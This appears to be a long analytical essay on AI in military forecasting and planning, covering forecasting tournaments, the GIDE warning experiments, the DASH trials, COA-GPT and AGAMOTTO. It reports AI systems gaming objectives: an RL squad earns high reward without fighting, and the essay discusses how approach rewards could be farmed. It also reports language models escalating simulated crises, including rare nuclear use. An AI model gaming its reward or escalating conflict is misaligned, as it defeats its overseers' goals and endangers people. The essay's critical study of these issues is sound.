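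The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches. Metaculus's comparison of Pros and bots is stronger evidence because both teams answered the same questions and the humans were chosen for their skill. It supports the claim that the two are nearly equal on short-term questions about public events, with neither clearly ahead.

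Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes even that. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their usual method. It adds that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, and that nobody has checked whether the leading systems are doing much the same. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, and its remark that the Pros win at Metaculus "by a large margin" does not fit the 2026 results. But its point about copying is important for military use, because secret questions have no market prices for a system to copy.

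Dominus (2026) tested part of this objection. By 11 August ForecastBench had scored 527 forecasters, and 442 of them did worse than the market price they had been given. After allowing for the number of tests, none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest, so the market price was hard for humans to beat too.

### Forecasting an opponent who hides

None of these results measures accuracy on military questions alone. Metaculus spread its spring questions over 17 categories, from elections to cryptocurrencies. If the 99 questions that the Pros answered were divided evenly among them, only about six concerned geopolitics. Even a perfect record on six questions would be weak evidence that a bot could predict an attack.

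Testing language models on past wars creates a different problem, called temporal leakage. A model may appear to predict an outcome that was in its training data or in a later article it found. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoids leakage from training data by using a war that began after the models' training ended. It also cites an earlier study, EvolveCast, which found that language models usually revised their forecasts too cautiously when new evidence arrived. That would be a serious fault in a warning system, since the clearest evidence of an attack may appear only in the last few days before it.

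Many forecasters succeed partly by expecting little to change. Metaculus tells its own bots to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is good advice on most questions because the status quo usually persists, which is also why the 12-month baseline does well in the ViEWS challenge. But a government planning a surprise attack wants its opponent to expect the status quo, and it will try to keep public evidence consistent with that expectation.

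An opponent may also produce false signs. About 15% of the alarms from the imaginary warning system described earlier were correct. An opponent that learned which signs the system uses could hide them and stage exercises to trigger false alarms. If this halved the system's detection rate and doubled its false alarms, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Its past accuracy figures would not reflect this change. Weather forecasters do not have this problem, because the weather does not respond to their forecasts.

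Secrecy affects human forecasters too, and better access to secret information may matter more than any difference in forecasting skill. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, American officials publicly warned that it might, relying partly on secret intelligence. An intelligence agency could give a language model the same reports as its analysts, record both sets of forecasts before the outcome was known and score them afterwards. This test would take years for rare events, but the agency could start with frequent ones, such as a unit leaving its base within the week. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British forecasting company, has already worked for the British government.

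Commanders also need answers to conditional questions, such as whether the enemy will attack if the commanders move their reserves. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters.

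Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a commander what to do. Armies tend to move their reserves when they already expect an attack, so attacks may be more common after such moves even if the moves deter some of them. The commander needs to know what the move itself would change. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study how well AI systems answer such questions. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on from there many times, then compare a system's forecast with the range of outcomes. However, a system that does well may only have learned how the game's opponents behave.

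## The Global Information Dominance Experiments: warning days in advance

In December 2020, US Northern Command, the headquarters that defends the American homeland, began testing software meant to detect signs that a rival power is about to move its forces. The trials became a series called the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). Unlike ViEWS, they drew on military intelligence as well as public data, and they served commanders who could respond to a warning by moving ships and aircraft.

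General Glen VanHerck headed both Northern Command and NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks from the air. In an interview with Air Force Magazine, he called it "unrealistic and unaffordable" to ring North America with enough weapons to stop every attack. He wanted to learn of an attack early enough to dissuade the opponent. In July 2021, he told reporters that the experiments had shown "the ability to see days in advance".

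### Three rounds in eight months

The American armed forces have 11 combatant commands. Some cover a region, such as the Indo-Pacific, and others cover a function, such as transport or space.

| Round | Participants | What they tried |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Northern Command, four other commands and Pentagon intelligence officials | Shared early-warning alerts in a table-top exercise, using old satellite images |
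| 22–23 March 2021 | All 11 commands | Three decision aids, in a worldwide scenario with two near-equal opponents |
| 8–15 July 2021 | All 11 commands, with allied observers | Earlier warning, threatened supply lines and machine-suggested responses, against one such opponent |

NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *U.S. Northern Command executes the second in a series* (2021) lists the March decision aids as Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia. Breaking Defense describes one tool that combined radar data, another that merged sensor readings with sources such as social media, and a third that gave the commands a shared three-dimensional picture of the battlefield. Neither account matches the names to the functions. Anduril, a defence company, sells a system called Lattice, which it advertises as a way to show operators decision points and recommendations instead of noise.

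The March round coincided with a NORAD flying exercise in the Arctic, so participants could react to real aircraft. They also had live data on which American aircraft were ready to fly, information planners usually had to get by telephone. A week later VanHerck said he had achieved his objectives. According to AFCEA's *NORTHCOM and NORAD Send Demand Signal to the Defense Department*, these were to show the value of shared information and to press the Pentagon to move faster, neither of which required measuring how often the warnings were right.

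The July round had three stages, according to NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment*. In the first, which was about earlier warning, a team gathered the signs that had accompanied 120 days of geopolitical events. In the second, an opponent interfered with American supply lines, which planners call contested logistics. VanHerck's example was the loss of the Panama Canal, which might force a ship carrying equipment from the Atlantic coast to the western Pacific to sail round South America. Transportation Command would need another route, Indo-Pacific Command would need to know what would arrive late, and Southern Command, whose region includes the canal, might have to help reopen it. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who planned the first three rounds, told Air Force Magazine that commands had previously not worked together on such problems until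 they were in front of the Secretary of Defense or the country's top general.

In the third stage, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center demonstrated Matchmaker, software that offered options for deterring an opponent in a crisis or defending against one in a conflict. The exercise linked these options to real American forces and to live stand-ins for the enemy. Strohmeyer said the machines produced options in real time, whereas staff would have used PowerPoint and Excel, and that humans made the final decisions. The public accounts do not explain how Matchmaker chose its options or whether they were better than the staff's own. Later work, such as the DASH experiments, took up that comparison.

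### From a car park to a list of options

VanHerck explained the warning mechanism at a Pentagon briefing, *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), with the example of a car park that matters to an opponent. Satellites, radars and other sensors already collect the data. Northern Command and its partners put it in a cloud that all the commands can reach and add commercial information. Software counts the cars over a period and calculates their average number. Staff set a limit, and the software raises an alert when the count passes it. They can then point a second sensor, such as an imaging satellite, at the car park.

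A person looks at the result, combines it with other intelligence and judges whether it matters. If it does, the commands work out responses together, using a database that shows which ships and aircraft are available. Strohmeyer's example was a rise in the number of vehicles at a bomber base. He did not want to wait until a cruise missile appeared over North America when the preparations for launching it might have been visible much earlier.

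VanHerck did not describe the alert rule in detail. In the simplest rule of this kind, *x* is today's count, *m* is the average and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies. The software raises an alert when

(*x* − *m*) / *s* ≥ *k*

where staff choose *k*. Suppose a car park holds 200 vehicles on average, with a standard deviation of 20. With *k* = 3 the limit is 260 vehicles, and with *k* = 2 it is 240. If an opponent starts preparing for an attack and adds ten vehicles a day, the count will reach 240 on the fourth day and 260 on the sixth, so the lower limit gives two more days of warning.

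Gaining those two days means accepting many more false alerts. If the counts follow a bell curve, an ordinary day's count exceeds the higher limit by chance about 0.13% of the time and the lower one about 2.3% of the time. A command watching 1,000 such places would get roughly 490 chance alerts a year with the higher limit and 8,300 with the lower one. Real counts also rise for harmless reasons, such as a training course or a family day at the base. The second sensor can catch a counting error, but it cannot rule out these causes, because the extra cars are really there.

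### What would count as seeing days ahead

This mechanism describes the present, such as there being more vehicles in a location than usual. A forecast would be that bombers will leave the base by Friday. In VanHerck's example, a person has to infer the forecast from the description.

His own explanation of the extra days is more modest than the phrase reporters picked up. He said that the information was not new and that analysts had been getting to it late. Suppose an opponent needs ten days to prepare an attack, and the first sign appears in a satellite image on day two. An analyst who opens the image on day seven gives the commander three days' notice, while software that flags it on day two gives eight. The five-day gain is real, but it comes entirely from reading the image sooner. If the opponent hid the preparations until day nine, the software would have nothing to detect before then.

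The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) took VanHerck to mean that the tools could someday predict the future with some reliability. That is a much stronger claim, and his example of how the software could help shows the difference. He asked Breaking Defense to imagine that the United States had known of Russia's March 2021 build-up near Ukraine three days earlier, which would have given diplomats more time to negotiate. But Russia did not invade until the following year, so a forecast of invasion that spring would have been wrong.

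To support the stronger claim, Northern Command would have to turn its alerts into forecasts that can be scored, such as a 30% chance that bombers will leave this base within 72 hours. It could then give the same data to analysts without the software and measure how many days of warning the software added and how many extra false alarms it produced.

It would also need to do this with live data. Colonel David Morgan, who ran analysis and experiments at the two commands, told Air Force Magazine that the first three rounds had mainly used historical data on what competitors had done. Anyone who knows when an opponent moved can find a limit that would have caught the move. A fairer test would set the limits using one set of events and try them on later ones. Morgan said the tools were already in real-time use in preparations for a fourth round, due in early 2022, and that the aim was to give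 warning sooner than traditional methods had.

The official accounts of the March and July rounds give no hit rate, false-alarm count or measured lead time. The Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) notes that much of the July round was classified. The closest thing to a result is a figure VanHerck gave for Pathfinder, a related project that applies machine learning to raw data from radars in northern North America. He said operators had previously left about 98% of that data unanalysed and the software could assess all of it. That is a good reason to want the software, but it doesn't help in judging whether an alert is right. Publishing the missing figures would show an opponent how often it had escaped notice, so secrecy is a fair reason to withhold them, but an independent team with clearances could still have checked them.

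### Choices that more time opens up

A commander who learns of a cruise missile after launch can do little except try to shoot it down. With several days' notice, VanHerck said, a commander could telephone the opponent, send a public message, or position forces to make an attack look less attractive. If these steps failed, the forces would also be better placed to fight.

At the briefing, a reporter asked whether this might become a self-fulfilling prophecy, with worried people interpreting a lot of new information to fit what they already suspected. VanHerck first answered that humans still made all the decisions. That hardly addressed the question, which was about human assumptions, and humans had also made all the decisions in the KGB's Operation RYAN. His second, better answer was that commanders can pick up the phone if they find out early, but may have only escalatory options left if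 they find out late.

The earliest alerts are the least reliable, as the two limits for the car park show. VanHerck's argument is sound for telephone calls, which do little harm if the alarm is false. But he also said that Space Command could offer options for threatening a competitor's space capabilities, and his argument is much weaker for those. A country that relies on some of its satellites to detect a missile attack may take a threat to them as preparation for one.

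Collecting evidence can also strengthen the suspicion that prompted it, as it did in RYAN. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, a commentary from the National Defense University, warns that a decision loop can reinforce its own assumptions. In GIDE, an alert leads staff to point more sensors at one place, where they will probably find more oddities than in a place nobody is watching. All 11 commands also see the same alert, so even if all 11 are concerned, their concern rests on a single warning.

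### How a response spoils the score

A commander's response can make a forecaster look more or less accurate than it is. For example, a forecaster might assign each of 100 alerts a 30% chance of being followed by an attack.

Suppose a forecaster issues 100 alerts, each giving a 30% chance of attack. If the forecasts are exactly right and the commander's response to each alert halves the danger, there will be about 15 attacks. The forecaster will seem to have doubled the risk, even though the forecasts were correct and the warnings prevented about 15 attacks. If the true chance is instead 10%, but the commander's response frightens the opponent and raises it to 30%, there will be about 30 attacks. The forecaster will get an excellent score, even though about 20 of those attacks happened only because people believed the forecasts.

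Scoring only the alerts to which nobody responded would not solve this, because commanders tend to ignore the alerts they find least convincing. A better approach would be to ask for two conditional forecasts each time, one with the planned response and one without it. Staff could then score the forecast that matched the actual decision, though not the other one.

Staff could also score the earlier links in the chain, before any response affects the opponent. They can check within hours whether a second satellite image confirms an alert. If they record the forecast secretly, they can check within days whether the extra vehicles at a base led to a flight. GIDE suits this scoring because every alert already prompts a second look.

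### Cheap prediction, scarce wars

A month before the first round, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence in War* that as prediction becomes easier for armies to obtain, demand for judgement and good data will rise, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction, in their sense, means filling in missing information, so software that recognises a car in a satellite image is predicting even if it forecasts nothing. Judgement means deciding what is worth having and what is worth risking.

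The car park example supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, because someone has to decide which car parks to watch and whether two more days of warning are worth 17 times as many chance alerts. Staff can make these decisions in advance and have the software apply them. But how to respond to a full car park at a bomber base depends on the political situation that week, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to make such choices case by case.

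They sort military tasks by how much data there is and how easily people can define what they want. Logistics suits automation because it has plenty of data and clear goals, while they leave strategy and command to humans because both are lacking. They want people and machines to work together on intelligence and planning, which have plenty of data but require hard judgements. GIDE doesn't fit into any one of these categories. There is plenty of data on parked vehicles but almost none on attacks by major powers. Logistics suits automation because peacetime bureaucracies keep it orderly, but it is no longer orderly when an opponent closes the Panama Canal.

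Their assumption that people would predict better than machines wherever data was scarce was reasonable in 2020, but by 2026 AI systems were nearly as accurate as skilled human forecasters on questions about public events. Their point about judgement does not depend on that assumption, since a commander with a perfect forecast would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

They also warn that a clever opponent will change the problem. In the example, an opponent could fill the car park with 300 vehicles one day in ten, with no attack planned. Once the software included those days in its baseline, the average would be 210 and the standard deviation about 36, and the upper limit would rise from 260 to about 318. On the day of the real attack, 300 vehicles would not trigger an alert.

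Goldfarb and Lindsay also fear that spreading judgement across many people will spread responsibility so widely that no one is accountable. The official accounts do not mention a real deployment that followed a GIDE alert, so nobody had to answer for a wrong one. It is not obvious who would have been responsible, since 11 commands were looking at the same screen.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to ask what a system is meant to do, whether its data supports its conclusions, and how its operators will understand its output. It compares predicting human behaviour with predicting the weather. Meteorologists have physical laws and enormous amounts of atmospheric data, yet they can forecast only about a week ahead. Forecasters of human behaviour have no such laws and have to infer intentions from words and actions. There have also been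 hundreds of uprisings at most, far too few to learn from in the same way. The paper therefore recommends extra scrutiny for any system that forecasts people's behaviour. It adds that some uncertainty never goes away, just as no amount of data would tell a player for certain what an opponent will choose in rock, paper, scissors.

They also warn that a system may fail when conditions differ from those in its training data, as models of shopping and traffic did when the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020. GIDE began that year. A 2019 baseline for parked cars would have been useless in many places by spring 2020, and every return to the office could have looked like an anomaly.

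Finding changes faster can still be useful. Probasco and colleagues accept that software can improve awareness, and they suggest a way to word its output more accurately. A system should report that unrest followed within a stated number of weeks in 90% of the cases with the same indicators, rather than announce a 90% chance of an uprising. This wording is better mainly because it prompts the reader to ask how many cases there were. If unrest followed in nine cases out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. A commander may well read both versions as a 90% chance, so the screen should also show the number of cases.

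### Into the Pentagon, and towards targets

In January 2023 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) relaunched the series with the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Dietlin, 2023, *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments*). Strohmeyer, who moved with the series, described the new version at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said that the experiments now ran every 90 days, compared with every 12 to 18 months for a normal exercise, and that software engineers sat beside the officers using their tools so that they could fix what did not work (CSIS, 2024, transcript of *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD*).

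Rounds five to eight, all in 2023, led to what the Pentagon called a minimum viable capability for connecting data and commanders across all its services. The eighth was the delivery test, and Strohmeyer said it was meant to find out whether users found the tools helpful in their daily work. Users are good judges of usefulness, but not of how accurate a warning system is.

The purpose had also widened. In 2021 VanHerck talked mostly about deterrence, though he always included options for defeating an opponent. By 2024 Strohmeyer was describing two levels of decision. At the upper level, leaders might decide where to send an aircraft carrier as a deterrent. At the lower level, officers would complete "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, and choose a missile to hit a ship or a site on land. The series had also worked from early on with Project Maven, which finds objects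 in imagery. Warning and targeting can use the same data and much the same routine, but a false alarm at the lower level may kill someone before anyone can check it against a second sensor.

VanHerck said in 2021 that the commands could field the GIDE software the next day. *Pentagon to expand industry pool for CJADC2 experimentation* (Albon, 2024) reports that the Pentagon held its first GIDE industry day in July 2024 so that more companies could bring tools to the experiments. MeriTalk reports that the CDAO added a spin-off, GIDE X, in spring 2025 because problems with combining data were keeping operators from using the tools fully.

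In July 2026, CDAO's *CJADC2* page still described the main series as quarterly. The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office that November and said that existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). In June the office had also begun Agent Network, a project that connects AI agents with military users. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents will analyse operational data and recommend courses of action, with predictive targeting among their first uses.

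## The DASH experiments and other tests of machine-made courses of action

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test whether software could help officers write courses of action. The first, in April, brought air battle managers and software developers together for two weeks. The second and third compared options made by software with those made by people.

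### Eight seconds against sixteen minutes

DASH-2, held in the summer, focused only on choosing the best available weapon to destroy a target that someone had already identified. Six companies and one in-house team watched crews do this without help, then had two weeks to build software for it. Crews with the software then competed against crews without it. The Air Force measured speed, quantity and quality, according to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official article.

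Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the series, gave the best-known figures at a conference that September. The crew produced three options in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* describes this as roughly 400 times faster, which is correct for the time per option:

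- crew: 960 seconds / 3 options = 320 seconds per option
- software: 8 seconds / 10 options = 0.8 seconds per option
- 320 / 0.8 = 400

The software produced its batch of ten options 120 times faster than the crew produced its three. Neither this ratio nor the 400-fold advantage per option includes the time needed to check the options. If an officer spends two minutes checking each of the software's ten, the job takes just over 20 minutes, longer than the crew took to write three. The software's advantage per option then falls to about 2.6 times, even if the crew's options need no checking.

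The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that General Claude said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said, it might recommend an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day. He partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in enough checks.

Henley's article is more enthusiastic, and its figures are hard to match with the general's. Henley writes that the machines generated 30 times more options than the crews, but the general's figures of ten and three give a ratio of only about three to one. Henley may be counting over a longer period, since two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley rates the software's accuracy as "on par" with the crews' and adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations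 from 70% to more than 90%.

If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are invalid. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read them all. No staff would do that, so software that generates this many solutions also has to select which ones people see.

### The 97% and the 48%

In DASH-3, in September 2025, seven teams worked with American, British and Canadian operators on complete courses of action. The problems included planning an air strike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. 97% of the best tool's options were what the Air Force called "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

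The gap is very large, but the 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% describes human work in general. If all seven teams had software that was right 80% of the time, and assessors graded 20 options from each, luck alone would raise the top team's score to about 91% on average. Henley does not give the number of options graded, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could have added some points to the winner's score but could hardly account for a 49-point gap. Comparing the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew, would remove the problem.

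Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems. Most participants knew air operations but not space, cyber or naval ones. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but under pressure the people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

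The company behind the 97% had also prepared thoroughly. Its developers had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. The preparation was legitimate, but the reported time of under a minute leaves out this human work, which made the result possible. A headquarters would have to repeat some of it whenever the mission or the data changed.

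"Viable" was also a matter of judgement, and experts on military plans often disagree. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four qualified planners graded the same 190 points in briefs written by language models and split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Another panel might therefore have given both sides in DASH-3 somewhat different percentages. A bias towards one side would matter more, and neither article mentions whether the assessors knew which plans came from a machine.

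Neither article describes an opponent who tried to defeat the plans. A plan can use suitable weapons, have enough fuel and still lose to an enemy who anticipates it. If a tool always favours the same approach route, an opponent who has studied a few of its plans will know to wait along that route. The simulation also did not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield.

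DASH-3 is therefore fairly good evidence that software with well-prepared data can write plans that obey the rules, and can do it faster than stressed people working outside their speciality. It is much weaker evidence about how the software compares with experienced staff doing familiar work, and it does not show whether the software's plans or the people's would win. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's breakdown of planning.

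### From a prompt to orders in COA-GPT

The Air Force did not name the companies in DASH-3, and its articles do not explain how their tools worked. COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the US Army's research laboratory, is easier to examine because Goecks and Waytowich (2024) published the instructions they gave it. They built it on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo.

The instructions tell the model to act as a commander's assistant and include a few lines of doctrine, such as the six forms of manoeuvre. The user adds the mission, a description of the terrain, and the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. The model must then give each friendly unit one of two orders: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. The user sees the plan on a map with a short summary and can ask for changes in ordinary language. The model revises the plan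 only in response to these comments. The system runs the plan in a simulator to grade it only after the user approves it.

Goecks and Waytowich tested this in a modified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The game's built-in software sent the enemy to fixed positions at three crossings, where they fired on anything that came within range. The score was:

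score = 10 × (units that crossed a bridge + enemy units destroyed − units that retreated over a bridge − own units lost)

Goecks and Waytowich ran each version of COA-GPT through 50 simulations, ten for each of five plans. Even without human comments, the text-only version beat the earlier AI methods on average, including one that had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After human comments, the best version scored 3.4% below an expert human player. COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods. The researchers suggest this was because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the expert steered the units throughout the battle.

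The model received the same two human comments on every plan. One called for sending both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and the other specified how to divide the ground force and attack the artillery. Because these are large parts of a battle plan, the higher scores after the comments show that the model could follow good tactical advice, but are not evidence that it could have found those tactics itself.

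An enemy that waits in fixed positions is also an easy test. In *IFPV* (2026), several AI agents write a plan together, and a simulated adversary then tries to defeat it. This method improved mission success by 19.4% over a language model that planned in a single step. The comparison was only with another machine, so it doesn't show how such plans compare with a human staff's.

### AGAMOTTO's squad that did not fight

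*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), a paper from the US Army Cyber Institute, uses reinforcement learning instead of asking a language model for a plan. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives points for the results and gradually learns to choose the actions that score highest.

AGAMOTTO is for junior leaders, who may have only a few hours to plan. A leader marks the mission, the route and the expected enemy position in the Tactical Assault Kit, mapping software that American forces already use. AGAMOTTO copies these into a simulator and can either play out the leader's plan or look for a better one. Corbett tested it on a digital copy of a training village in California, with about ten soldiers on each side and no vehicles, artillery or aircraft. The friendly squad had to destroy the enemy squad. He allowed six hours of computing on a machine that costs $4,000 to $5,000.

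Simulating a leader's route worked, although the simulated soldiers could not scout ahead or take cover in buildings. The search for a better plan failed in all five versions Corbett tried.

| Version | Average reward | Enemies killed per run | Own losses per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
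| Fewer rewards for combat | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

Every version finished within four hours, and the rewards leveled off, which normally suggests that training succeeded. But the three versions with the highest rewards killed nobody. Corbett thinks the program settled too early on paths that were better than their immediate alternatives but far from the best.

His list of rewards suggests another possible reason a squad could score 8.66 with no deaths on either side. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each soldier killed, so killing all ten earned 9.5. Moving closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points per decision, and a run could last 5,000 steps. If the squad made one decision per step, it could earn up to 10 points by approaching the enemy without firing. Moving away lost only 0.0008 points, so even walking back and forth would have earned points overall. Corbett does not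 report that the squad did this.

Corbett proposes to start the search from the leader's own plan. One method he is considering, advantage-weighted actor-critic, trains the program to copy the actions in an example, giving each a weight of exp(*A*/*λ*). *A* is the estimated advantage of the action over the average one in that situation, and *λ* controls how much more weight better actions get. An action with *A* equal to *λ* gets about 2.7 times the weight of an average one. The program can then improve on the example by collecting rewards. Corbett has not tested this yet. It might well save time, but the program would be refining the leader's existing idea, and a badly chosen reward could still steer it toward a bad plan.

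### How a forecast of the enemy disappears into a ranking

A human staff forecasts the enemy's options before writing its own. Park and colleagues warn that if this forecast is poor, the manoeuvre plans based on it may fail and put troops at greater risk. The tests of machine planners mostly avoid this difficulty by giving the software information that a real staff would have to estimate. COA-GPT received the true position of every enemy unit, and AGAMOTTO took the expected position from the leader's map. In DASH-3, the briefing documents included each weapon's probability of defeating a given target.

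An example shows what can go wrong. Suppose intelligence staff estimate a 60% chance that the enemy will defend the northern bridge and a 40% chance that it will defend the southern one. The software has two plans.

| Plan | Chance of success if the enemy defends the north | Chance of success if the enemy defends the south | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| B | 70% | 65% | 68% |

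If the software simulates the plans only against the most likely enemy option, it will rank A first, with 90% against 70%. But B has the better overall chance. With *p* for the probability that the enemy defends the north, A is the better plan only if

0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) > 0.7*p* + 0.65(1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be above 69%. The ranking correctly reports the simulations, but a commander who sees only the list cannot tell that A's first place depends on a forecast the intelligence staff would not support. An officer who had drawn up both plans by hand would probably remember that A needs the enemy in the north. An opponent who learned that the software preferred A would defend the south, where A fails four times out of five.

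Better software could simulate both cases, and a better display could show the 69% threshold beside the staff's 60%. Neither would help with enemy options that nobody had entered. Work by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, gives some idea of how much language models leave out. They tested models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out its problem before proposing solutions. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 specific points for grading a model's brief.

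The best of 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the points right. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that the model had to infer. The models were worst at identifying what information the commander would need (31%) and when the commander would have to decide (38%), both of which involve looking ahead to what the enemy might do. About 60% of the failures were omissions.

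One crisis involved American forces protecting civilians in Cuba. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the Cuban government's vulnerabilities and, separately, called for publishing evidence of killings. The point of the commander's approach was to weaken the government by protecting civilians, but the brief never explained how that would work. Because the flaw was an omission, an officer reviewing the brief would find no wrong sentence to correct.

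Every brief the models wrote also contained three to five of the specific mistakes that the experts had listed, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Such mistakes could make a doubtful forecast about the enemy look certain in a plan. However, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, because a human team takes a week or more to write one. It is unclear whether a human staff would leave out less, especially since the crews in DASH-3 forgot much of what they had read.

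Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the machine's options as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Starting with a draft saves time, but the crew may correct the draft and never consider the plans it would otherwise have written.

### Measurable goals and the value of more options

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, objects to how COA-GPT scores plans. He compares the scoring to the body count, the number of enemy dead that American leaders used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the number to please their superiors, and it was a poor guide to how determined the Viet Cong were to keep fighting. In a study he cites, only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

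COA-GPT's score subtracts the force's own losses but counts every unit equally. A plan that gets all 16 units across the river, destroys all 17 enemy units and loses eight of its own would score 250. So would a plan that gets all 16 across, destroys nine and loses none. A commander who has to fight again the next day would probably choose the second plan, while one who has to clear the way for a larger force might choose the first. The published scoring rules give no points for reaching the objective.

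Gallitelli gives a longer list of what the score leaves out, including harm to civilians, the will of the population, the legitimacy of the force and the long-term consequences of the battle. A plan that bypasses the enemy may achieve more than one that destroys the enemy, but it scores lower. He also objects that the simulation has no fog of war, since COA-GPT has the location of every unit.

The comparison with Vietnam only partly fits COA-GPT. Its language model was not trained on the score and did not receive it while writing a plan, so it could not have tailored its plans to score well. The danger would come later, if officers used the scores to choose between plans or competing products. The comparison fits AGAMOTTO better, because it was trained on its points and scored many without doing what the mission required. Designers can add further measures, and this should work well for fuel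 or ammunition. But there is no agreed measure of legitimacy, so a designer would have to leave it out or substitute something easy to count.

Gallitelli does not oppose such systems. He notes that a staff usually has time to evaluate only two or three courses of action, while COA-GPT could produce dozens with different manoeuvres and risks. He wants a later version to give uncertainty ranges with its scores and to revise the plan during the battle. He also wants specialist teams to attack the software to find its weaknesses before the enemy does.

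More options are most useful when time is very short. US Army guidance then allows the commander to rely on experience and intuition and have the staff develop just one course of action. If the intuition is wrong, no alternative is ready, so even two workable ones would help. Senior officers who advise a government on whether to use force can be in a similar position, because they have to explain quickly, often after little sleep, which military options are realistic and what each might lead to. Software could work through more combinations of forces, terrain and weather than a tired staff could. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could attack from several directions, each with its own risks and need for tankers, jamming and other support. Planners could keep several of these routes open as the situation changed.

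An adviser with an hour to spare cannot read 300 options, and a shortlist of five similar plans is little better than a single plan, so the benefit depends on how the software chooses its shortlist. A useful test would count how often the shortlist contains a plan that the staff had not thought of and, after examining it, preferred to their own. The Air Force's articles on DASH give the number of options and the share that were viable, but not this count.

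### Language models in simulated crises

A viable option can still be far too aggressive. The staff in DASH already had a mission, but in a crisis an adviser may have to recommend whether to fight at all. Researchers have tested what language models would recommend by putting them in charge of imaginary states or asking them to advise real ones.

In 2024 Rivera and co-authors had models run invented nations in wargames. Most of the models escalated the conflict, some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the escalations as sudden and following no reliable pattern. Also in 2024, Lamparth and co-authors found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced the models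 in both studies, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

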